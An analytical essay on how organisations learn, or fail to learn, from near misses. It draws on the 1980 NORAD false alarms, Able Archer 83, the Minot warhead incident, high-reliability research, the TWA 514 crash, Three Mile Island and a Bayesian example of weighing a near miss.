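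Funding for a separate test facility came after the false warnings became public. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, put the cost at $16 million. Approvals that would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the facility began operating in September 1980. GAO concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur. This substantial repair let the Air Force rely on rapid warning with more confidence than before.

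### The 46-cent chip

The false warnings of 1980 had another cause. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that their lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of those zeros with twos, so messages meant to confirm that the warning system worked reported attacks instead. NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending.

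On 28 May, displays at two command posts briefly showed thousands of missiles. The figures at SAC vanished after six seconds, nobody called a conference, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The public did not learn of this precursor for decades.

The same fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from accounts that sometimes disagree. At about 2:25 a.m. SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines.

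By then the officers at all the command posts believed the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, as the procedure for that conference required. The episode lasted about 33 minutes.

Kimball (2019) says the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call on the night of the June fault telling him that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979. The hour of the call and the figure of 2,200 fit the June fault better, but an earlier report of 250 missiles in the same story does not.

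NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June false warnings appeared again. A memorandum in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) described the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. SAC again ordered crews to start their engines, three days after learning that the system was producing false warnings. It continued its alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

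### What the 1980 reviews changed

The main public review came from two senators, a Democrat and a Republican. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) listed many improvements. NORAD added checks on outgoing messages and a display of what it was transmitting. It also changed the line-test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.

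One change went further than a repair. SAC's duty officer had previously had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's message with data arriving directly from the sensors. The command no longer assumed that one channel was enough, and it had changed a decision based on that assumption. This does not fit a strong form of the doctrine view, in which organisations only ever replace parts.

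Hart and Goldwater did not challenge rapid warning itself. They wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They called the order to start engines prudent and thought it necessary to take this step very early. The confusion on 3 June troubled them mainly because it made them wonder whether controllers could handle a real attack that began with stray data.

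*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that if planners assume the Soviet Union may attack at any minute, that assumption will dominate both the checklists and the "sound judgement" that is supposed to correct them. The second engine start on 6 June is good evidence for this argument.

The technical work was thorough. An appendix to the senators' report records an inspection of more than 3,000 wires and four separate analyses of whether tarnish had made the chip fail, all of which concluded that it had not. Consultants were also studying how people worked with the warning computers. None of the listed work examined whether starting bomber engines at the first sign of attack was worth the danger.

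GAO's review could not have addressed this question either. Jack Brooks, the House committee chairman who requested it, wanted to know what had gone wrong and whether the rules for buying government computers were to blame. Hart and Goldwater had proposed exempting the warning system from those rules, which came from the Brooks Act. GAO found no connection between the rules and the false alerts, and thought a special exemption was unwarranted. It may well have been right, but Congress was now arguing over procurement, and no answer to that question could have been evidence against the doctrine.

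Some officials had private doubts. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the 1979 incident that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in June 1980 that the situation was very serious. But Brown also told Carter privately that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action, the same reassurance officials gave in public. He seems to have believed it, and a review can protect a doctrine even when no one is hiding doubts about it.

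### Was it reasonable to keep the doctrine?

The senators had a serious argument for accepting many false alarms. Starting the engines early does little harm and can be reversed, whereas starting them too late could mean losing the whole bomber force on the runway. The officers who dismissed the June warnings were also part of the planned defences, unlike the fitter who happened to cross the depot's yard. They had good reasons to disbelieve the warnings, since the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

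According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that circumstances helped. Officers might have been quicker to launch aircraft if relations with Moscow had been worse that week, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

According to the senators' figures, the command posts held 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. If those detections were spread evenly, the chance that one would begin during a given 32-minute false alarm was about 1 in 170 (147 × 32 minutes, divided by the 787,680 minutes in the period). Such a coincidence would have removed the officers' best reason to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors showed nothing, though it would not have started a war by itself. The chance was small on any single night, but the chance of at least one coincidence grows with every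 false alarm, and in 1962 a false attack and a real object had coincided.

NORAD could not have reliably estimated that longer-term risk. Its spokesmen thought that equipment produced false messages two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

The more damaging gap is that neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO investigated how Soviet forces might respond to an American alert. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an alert, put their own forces on alert in reply and set off a chain reaction. The claim that early precautions were safe depended on the answer, but an unnamed defence official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The doctrine may have been right, but the reviews could not have shown that it was wrong, so an outsider can learn very little from its survival.

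Meanwhile, American planning increasingly depended on speed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that an option to launch missiles while under attack had entered war plans in the late 1970s and weakened the older requirement to confirm an attack first. GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the earlier alarms. GAO's summary of that testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, adds that false events continued despite the repairs.

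Decades later, defenders of the doctrine still used the senators' review as evidence for it, although the review had never tested the doctrine. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, cites the review against critics, including the former defence secretary William Perry, who think that land-based missiles on high alert are dangerous.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff held an annual exercise called Able Archer, in which they practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September and American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Analysts still dispute whether the exercise nearly caused a war, so it is a hard test for any theory of learning from near misses.

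According to the History News Network and others, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was a cover for a first strike and prepared to pre-empt it. An American Special National Intelligence Estimate of May 1984 noted an elaborate Soviet reaction, including extra intelligence flights and heightened readiness among air units in East Germany and Poland, but judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A second estimate that August gave a similar assessment.

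The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which was separate from the agencies that wrote those estimates, examined the matter after a retiring general, Leonard Perroots, complained about how the agencies had handled it. Perroots had been a senior intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise and had advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet moves. The board thought this decision fortunate but poorly informed. In its 1990 report, the board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). It also criticised the 1984 estimates as overconfident. The report became public in 2015, after the National Security Archive had spent 12 years trying to obtain it.

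The historian Simon Miles rejects the board's account. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet-bloc intelligence followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise. He also argued that the KGB's programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, which features heavily in the alarming accounts, was still too undeveloped to bring anyone to the brink of war. If Miles is right, there was no near miss, and the analysts of 1984 were right.

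Later American document releases strengthen part of the opposing case. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, describe intelligence records showing that fighter-bombers in East Germany, loaded with nuclear bombs, went on 24-hour alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The records establish that the Soviet military did something dangerous, but not what Soviet leaders believed. SAC started its bombers' engines on 6 June 1980 when officers had every reason to think the warning false, and American senators called an identical step taken three days earlier prudent. A Soviet commander could have armed aircraft for similar reasons without expecting an attack.

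Miles's evidence seems more useful for judging what the Soviets expected, and the American records for judging what Soviet units did. Minutes of meetings between top Soviet leaders would help most, but few are available. On present evidence, one can reasonably doubt that war was close and still think that forces on both sides were in a state where a mistake could have had very serious consequences.

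The board's criticism of the estimates may still hold even if Miles is right about the event, because analysts can reach a true conclusion while giving too little weight to evidence against it. In 1984 the calm reading was also the convenient one, because it implied that American exercises and deployments were not frightening anybody. That is a reason to examine closely how the analysts reached it, though it does not show that they were wrong.

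### What changed Reagan's views

President Reagan's views of the Soviet Union changed around this time, but the dates rule out the official reviews as the cause. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in peace. The first intelligence estimate came four months later and reached the opposite conclusion about Soviet fears. The board's report appeared after he had left office.

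Several other things could have moved Reagan. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. He also received a briefing on the American nuclear war plan that autumn. He later learned of Soviet fears through reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Able Archer played an important part in the change. But Reagan had already met the Soviet ambassador privately and begun to explore better relations in February 1983, so the exercise probably reinforced a shift already under way.

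Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. A film, a briefing, secret reports and conversations had changed one of his strategic assumptions, while deterrence remained official doctrine throughout. He was also the one person with the authority to act on the change without persuading a committee.

### The warheads that flew to Louisiana

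An incident in August 2007 is harder to explain with the doctrine view. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six, all under one wing, carried nuclear ones. The navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, and the aircraft flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. For about 36 hours nobody knew that the warheads were missing. They were not armed, but a crash could have scattered plutonium, and for much of that time they had none of the security that nuclear weapons require.

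The Air Force's first investigation fits Perrow's expectations well. Investigators described the incident as isolated and blamed a decline in weapons-handling standards at the two bases. The Air Force removed several commanders and withdrew dozens of airmen from nuclear duties.

Later reviews went much further. In February 2008 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Air Force's attention to its nuclear mission had been declining since the Cold War ended. Then officials discovered a second mistake. As the National Security Archive notes, the military had sent nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006. An admiral from outside the Air Force investigated, and in June 2008 Defence Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. A further task force under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary,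 called for the service to reorganise its nuclear forces. In 2009 the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command.

This was belief-changing learning at a high level. Air Force leaders had assumed that nuclear weapons would stay safe as one duty among many, and they stopped organising the service on that assumption. The most powerful people in the organisation also lost their jobs because of the change, which a simple account of self-protection would not predict. However, the change took a second incident and a defence secretary with the authority to dismiss them.

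The outside reviewers were independent of the Air Force's leadership but not of its nuclear doctrine. Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's task force, had once commanded SAC, and Schlesinger had helped to shape American nuclear strategy in the 1970s. Both reviews treated deterrence as a mission that the Air Force had neglected, so they responded to a nuclear near miss by recommending more attention, staff and prestige for nuclear weapons. This was not necessarily evasive, since a loading error provides little evidence about whether deterrence prevents war. It does, however, bear on the risks of keeping the weapons that deterrence requires.

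The new priority also took a long time to reach the people handling the weapons. In 2014, five years after creating Global Strike Command, the Air Force found that dozens of its missile officers had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. Further reviews described crews who feared that anything less than a perfect score would end their careers.

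## The view that organisations can learn without an accident

The missile officers who cheated on their tests feared that one wrong answer would end their careers. On American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, by contrast, anyone on the flight deck, however junior, had a duty to halt flying at once if he saw something dangerous. His superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for a mistaken halt, and they often congratulated him in public if he had been right.

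Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described this rule in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, after following two aircraft carriers, under four captains, through their training and across the Pacific. They helped found research on high-reliability organisations. Their work underlies the most hopeful view of near misses, which is that people can learn to treat a small failure as a reason to doubt their beliefs, and can correct those beliefs before anybody dies.

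### What researchers saw on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier seemed unlikely to operate reliably. Crews launched and landed planes on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so, and probably nobody in the Navy knew every task aboard.

The researchers were struck by how many people checked each safety-critical step. Cables stop each aircraft as it lands, and separate teams set the cables' four engines by hand to match its weight. Up to a dozen people around the ship might listen as the teams confirmed the settings. Experienced listeners ignored most of the chatter and reacted almost instantly to anything that did not fit. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the *Enterprise*, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

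Rochlin and colleagues even thought the constant turnover helped. New officers arrived with new ideas and long-serving petty officers defended the old ways, so somebody was always questioning the standard procedures. The researchers considered a stable, unchallenging routine more dangerous because it lets people relax.

High-reliability researchers found similar habits ashore. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described air traffic controllers who gathered behind a busy colleague, without being told to, to watch for aircraft getting too close. Paul Schulman (1993) found that staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California accepted that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail, so they treated their procedures as unfinished and kept revising them.

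### From a small failure to a doubt about the model

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in high-reliability organisations are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive to front-line work, ready to recover from surprises, and willing to let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. Weick and Sutcliffe argued that such people see a near miss as a sign of danger where others would see proof of safety.

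At the solvent depot, these habits would have made a difference months before the spill. The technician who freed the gauge for the second time would have reported it as a failure, although nothing had spilled. His supervisor would have rejected "sticky gauge" as an explanation and asked what else touched the same solvent. The backup switch did, so they would have tested the assumption that the two devices failed independently, which was the depot's reason for filling tanks with nobody there. Because the technician had seen the residue, his opinion would have counted for more than the depot manager's.

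This is an attractive account of how double-loop learning could begin with a trivial event, but it depends on what the supervisor asks. If he asks only how to stop the gauge sticking, the same alertness will lead to better maintenance of the gauge without changing the organisation's assumptions about risk.

### Two descents towards Dulles

In October 1974 a crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, heard that they were "cleared" for an approach to runway 12. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude for the last part of the approach. He had seen that figure on the side view of his chart and overlooked a higher minimum on the overhead view. The aircraft reached 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, where the ground rises almost that high, but landed safely. The crew realised what they had done only afterwards.

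Their airline had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and had promised not to punish anyone for what it learned. The crew reported the descent. According to *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates air accidents, the airline then contacted the Dulles control tower. The airline came to believe that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline decided it did not need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. It sent its crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

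By the standards of high-reliability research, this was a promising start, since the crew admitted a mistake that nobody else had noticed and the airline acted on it. But the check with the other pilots was weak. A pilot studying a chart on the ground because a colleague has asked about it is likely to read it more carefully than a crew flying an approach. A small group could also miss a common error. If one pilot in ten would misread the chart, five pilots would all read it correctly 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Asking pilots to read the chart also did not test for the captain's main mistake, which was about what the clearance allowed.

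On 1 December, about six weeks later, high winds at Washington's other airport forced Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. When it was 44 miles away, a controller cleared it for the same approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer began to descend. The captain then noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with his crew, and decided the clearance allowed them to go lower. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

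Half an hour before the crash, another crew had received a similar clearance. Their captain asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted a radar-guided approach, and landed without trouble. His question exposed the gap in a system that relied on every pilot to have the same doubt.

### What changed after the crash

The airline had told the Dulles tower about the near miss, but aviation had no established way to pass such a warning quickly to other airlines. FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, which identifies the airline as United, suggests that wider circulation of the airline's findings might have prevented the crash. That is plausible, but it leaves out that the FAA, which had the power to change the procedure, had already been warned. According to the accident report, the US Air Force and TWA, the airline whose aircraft later crashed, had both told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared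 for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. FAA witnesses said they had known of no potential misunderstanding, but NTSB rejected this.

The FAA's procedures relied on crews cleared for an approach to keep clear of the ground by using the published chart. Pilots, in turn, had grown used to controllers steering them by radar and assumed that no controller would clear them towards a hill.

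After the crash, the FAA gave up its assumption. It required controllers to state altitude restrictions with these clearances, began adding automatic altitude alerts to their radar displays, and ordered airlines to fit equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. This was lasting, belief-changing learning. The FAA credits the warning equipment and its successor with helping to cut the rate at which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. The October descent had exposed the same misunderstanding in the same place without killing anyone, but it had changed only the wording of one airline's advice.

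The board split three to two over what had gone wrong. The majority blamed the crew's decision on unclear procedures. Francis McAdams and Haley dissented, arguing that there had been no real confusion over terms and that the controller and the pilots had failed to use the system properly. Their view would have called for people to follow the existing rules better. Yet they also noted other controllers' testimony that they would have handled the flight in much the same way, which makes it hard to treat the fault as one controller's lapse.

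### A place to report mistakes

Witnesses at the accident hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme, and in August it arranged for NASA to run the programme. According to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the FAA wanted a neutral and respected third party to handle the reports. The FAA paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and provided its immunity rules, but did not collect the reports itself.

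ASRS opened in April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* counts 1,464 reports in the first quarter, from which the staff produced 130 alert bulletins. The FAA and others responded to 108 of these. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says that reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. By its twentieth anniversary, the system had processed more than 338,000 reports and, by its own account, had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. Airlines later set up their own programmes, and NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the FAA gives pilots who use them limited immunity from discipline.

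These figures show that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient, but they are weaker evidence that organisations learn. NASA ASRS wrote that the system had undoubtedly saved lives, which may well be true, but its anniversary newsletter supported the claim with counts of reports, alerts and studies. The reports also came mostly from pilots, who sent about 95 per cent of them in March 1996. Controllers sent about 3 per cent, although the misunderstanding over Flight 514 had involved both groups. And a reporting system can pass a warning to the FAA without making the FAA act on it, as the Air Force and TWA had already discovered.

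### Which near misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses. This is a broader test than any single crash can provide. They used Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, with fixed effects, which give each airline its own baseline. The method therefore mainly compares each airline with itself at other times, so lasting differences between careful and careless airlines should not distort the result.

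Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the possible danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Madsen said more specifically in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before.

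This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view, because it comes from real organisations over 18 years and shows that an airline can learn without crashing. But it also limits that view considerably. If airlines learn from a near miss only when they already know its type to be deadly, their learning still depends on an accident, possibly one that happened years ago to someone else. The airlines did not learn from the near misses that did not fit their risk models, although those are the ones that should do most to change a model.

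The study cannot show how the airlines improved, because the accident counts would look the same whether pilots followed the existing rules more carefully or managers dropped a bad assumption. Frightening incidents may also attract regulators, whose intervention could explain some of the improvement.

The researchers gave Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of the risks that airlines overlook. On 5 March 2000 the plane ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had come in steeply and fast, an approach that had worked there before.

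Better data do not always make clear what a near miss means. A Georgetown University release describes a month of tracking on airport taxiways, in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and six times at Minneapolis-St Paul. The researchers asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft close together. Georgetown reports that such events happened 31 per cent more often at Atlanta, but by its own counts the rate there was slightly lower, at 8.3 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft against 9.3, because Atlanta had nearly four times as many encounters. There were too few events to show much about either airport's risk of a collision.

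### The valve at Davis-Besse

An engineer in the nuclear power industry drew the right conclusion from a near miss but could not get it to the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor system. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, even as the system lost water. Operators saw the level rising, concluded that there was plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and the operators found and isolated the open valve after about 20 minutes.

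The strategic assumption was that the pressuriser level showed whether the reactor had enough water. Operators learned this in training, along with a strong warning against letting the pressuriser fill completely. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the event contradicted the assumption. In February 1978 he wrote to colleagues that the same sequence at full power could have uncovered the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. Staff in another department raised the concern that his instructions might cause the system to overfill. Nobody answered them, and the company did not send the instructions to its customers.

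On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also trusted the pressuriser level and cut back the pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident set out the history of Dunn's warning in its report that October.

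Dunn had treated an event that hurt nobody as evidence against the model, as Weick and Sutcliffe would want. But nobody had both the duty and the authority to settle his question. In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates reports of incidents among them. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competing companies accepted this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed an accident at any plant could bring down the whole industry.

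The institute gave the industry a way to pass on warnings like Dunn's, but that was not always enough. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse itself found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits for years and had come to treat them as routine.

### Carroll's stages of learning

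The organisational researcher John Carroll studied how nuclear and chemical plants review incidents, and in 1998 he warned of "root cause seduction". Naming a single cause reassures people that they are in control, and reviewers tend to prefer causes they know how to fix. For example, a team can add a missing step to a procedure and close the file, but it has no such easy remedy for a conflict between production and safety.

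Carroll, Jenny Rudolph and Sachi Hatakenaka later described four stages of learning. In local learning, knowledge stays with the people doing the work, as when one technician at the depot knows how to free the gauge. Constrained learning relies on written rules and compliance, so managers would issue a procedure for sticking gauges and check that everyone followed it. Open learning begins when people admit that they do not understand the problem and invite other views. In deep learning, they also have the skill to examine how the whole system produces its failures, including how their own beliefs contribute.

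These stages help explain why a plant can become much safer without its staff getting better at questioning how it is run. Much of the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island, such as standard training and regular inspections, was constrained learning. It was valuable because operators who follow well-tested procedures make fewer mistakes. But staff who have learned to see every departure from procedure as an error may find it hard to report that a procedure is wrong.

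### The exchange of 1994

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book on nuclear weapons accidents, with contributions from both schools. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that Sagan had turned a set of field observations into a theory that good management can prevent accidents. La Porte and his colleagues had asked how certain organisations performed so well. They had not claimed that these organisations' practices were enough to prevent accidents, or that any organisation could adopt them.

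Perrow welcomed Sagan's attention to power and group interests, and still held that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. Sagan argued for a more political account of reliability, in which leaders may have priorities other than safety and people who report errors may suffer for it. La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow that the two schools were mostly asking different questions and need not be rivals.

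La Porte's complaint was fair, because Rochlin and colleagues had called their conclusions preliminary and said that their limited exposure did not give them a complete picture. But if nobody claims that these practices are sufficient, a manager who adopts them cannot conclude from the research that the next near miss will correct a mistaken belief. Sagan and Perrow could not show that the practices made no difference, because even if some accidents are inevitable, how often they happen can vary greatly.

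### Organisations chosen for their success

Researchers picked the carriers, the air traffic controllers and a Californian electricity grid because they had excellent records, but an excellent record can be the result of luck. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident every year. About 82 of them will get through ten years without one. A researcher who visits only those 82 will find habits they share and may conclude that these habits kept them safe, although the other 18 plants were no more dangerous.

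Luck is a poor explanation for the landings on the *Enterprise*. If wrong settings had been destroying aircraft at a rate of three per million settings, the chance of a million settings without a loss would have been only about 5 per cent. Crews repeated the task hundreds of times a day and soon saw the result, so they had plenty of evidence about whether their methods worked. Nobody gets such evidence about reactor meltdowns or accidental nuclear war. The best-supported findings of high-reliability research therefore concern frequent tasks with quick feedback, where it is also easiest to learn from small failures.

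The researchers also studied parts of organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks and that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent the organisations around them. The habits can also lapse quickly. An article from APSF (2003), an anaesthesia patient safety foundation, discussed the American submarine *Greeneville*, which had sunk a Japanese training ship two years earlier. Crew members whose jobs required them to question their commander did not do so, and the article concluded that the submarine had gone from high to low reliability within hours. That may be a good description, but it shows how easily the theory could become impossible to refute. If an organisation counts as highly reliable only until it has an accident, no accident can count against high-reliability practices.

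The difference between executing a plan well and questioning it was also visible on the carriers. While the researchers were aboard, the Navy saved money by cutting one ship's preparation for deployment by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the risks were visibly higher. A sailor had the authority to stop flying because of an immediate danger, but not to change the budget or the sailing date. Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready until matters had gone much too far. Schedule pressure had a similar effect at NASA.

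Procedures may also remain in use after the reasons for them have gone. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an inspector who asked why one member of a gun crew stood where he did during a drill. Nobody knew until a First World War veteran recognised it as the position of the man who held the horses. A crew could perform that drill perfectly for decades without learning whether it still made sense.

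Even the carrier crews had learned from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy's written flight procedures as a record of past errors, which told crews what to avoid but not how to do the job well. When they wrote, the Soviet Union was fitting out a large new carrier, and its navy had no experience of operating one. They expected the Soviet navy to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and thought some sailors would die during that training unless the Soviets were remarkably lucky.

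## How much one near miss should change a belief

A company that fears an explosion may have only one near miss to learn from, unlike a navy practising landings. Many participants in Tinsley's experiments took a near miss as a sign of strength, while Weick and Sutcliffe would take it as a sign of danger. Either reading can be right, because a near miss contains both a failure and a success. How much weight each deserves depends on how often the two would occur together in a safe system and in a dangerous one.

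### Bayes' rule at a second depot

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. The new odds on an explanation, relative to a rival, are the odds before the event multiplied by how probable the event would be if the explanation were true, divided by how probable it would be if the rival were true. An event that is equally likely under both explanations should leave the odds unchanged, however frightening it was.

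Suppose the solvent company opens a second depot, where a gauge is again the first barrier against a spill and an automatic switch is the last. Each filling is a demand, an occasion on which the barriers have to work. The managers consider two models of the depot. In the sturdy model, the gauge fails on one filling in 1,000, and when it does, the switch also fails one time in 100. In the weak model, the gauge fails on one filling in 50, and the switch then also fails one time in four, perhaps because the same residue clogs both. The managers give the weak model a 10 per cent chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 9.

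One night the gauge sticks, and the switch stops the pump. The chances of each result on any one filling are:

| Result of one filling | Sturdy model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge works | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Gauge fails, switch works (near miss) | 0.00099 | 0.015 |
| Both fail (accident) | 0.00001 | 0.005 |

The switch's success favours the sturdy model by only 1.32 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.75), because even the weak model's switch works three times in four. The gauge's failure favours the weak model by 20 to 1 (1/50 ÷ 1/1,000). The near miss as a whole therefore favours the weak model by about 15 to 1 (0.015 ÷ 0.00099).

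The managers also have to count the fillings on which nothing went wrong. Each one favours the sturdy model by about 1.02 to 1 (0.999 ÷ 0.98). If the near miss came in the depot's first ten fillings, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The starting odds on the weak model are 1/9, or 0.111.
2. The near miss multiplies them by 15.15, which gives 1.68.
3. Nine quiet fillings divide them by 1.19 (1.0194⁹), which gives 1.42.
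4. Odds of 1.42 to 1 are a probability of 1.42 ÷ 2.42, or about 59 per cent.

If there had been 100 fillings, the 99 quiet ones would divide the odds by 6.69 instead, giving odds of 0.25 to 1, or a probability of about 20 per cent. With one near miss in 143 fillings, the weak model's probability returns to roughly 10 per cent, and with one in 300 it falls to about 0.5 per cent. The number of fillings can therefore determine whether the same near miss is a reason to abandon a belief or part of a record that strongly supports it.

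### Who or what stopped the accident

The spill at the first depot was different because the gauge and the switch both failed, and a passing fitter pressed the emergency stop. If these two models applied there, a double failure would favour the weak one by 500 to 1 (0.005 ÷ 0.00001). The fitter was equally likely to be passing under either model, so his presence does not affect the ratio, and the spill is as strong evidence against the two devices as a fire would have been.

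The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics makes a similar distinction when it grades near midair collisions. It grades a case as critical when chance, rather than anything a pilot did, prevented the collision, and it counts a gap of less than 100 feet as critical. A lower grade covers cases in which the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted.

It can be hard to tell whether a barrier worked or was merely present. Pilots flying by sight are supposed to look out for other aircraft and steer clear. AVweb's *Why See and Avoid Doesn't Work* describes how researchers at the University of Washington calculated how often aircraft would collide if they moved as randomly as gas molecules. Real collisions closely matched the prediction, and the researchers concluded that looking out might work 14 per cent of the time. That figure depends on how well a gas represents air traffic.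 Still, the comparison shows that a pilot could fly for years without a collision and wrongly credit good lookout for most of them.

### Counting demands and stating rival models

The managers could do their calculation because they knew how many fillings there had been. Fillings are easy to count, but it is unclear what would count as one demand on a missile warning system.

Organisations can gather evidence faster by combining their records. Tamuz (2004) explains in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that American nuclear regulators pool reports of serious near accidents because any one plant has too few to study. But information about events that fall short of the official definition stays at the plant, and pooling works only if the plants are alike in the ways that affect the risk. For example, a hundred uneventful fillings with clean solvent are poor evidence about a depot where residue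 builds up.

Analysts can also use smaller errors, which are more common and so provide more data. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* used simple operational errors in air traffic to predict when aircraft would come dangerously close to each other. However, predicting these near accidents doesn't show how often one becomes a collision.

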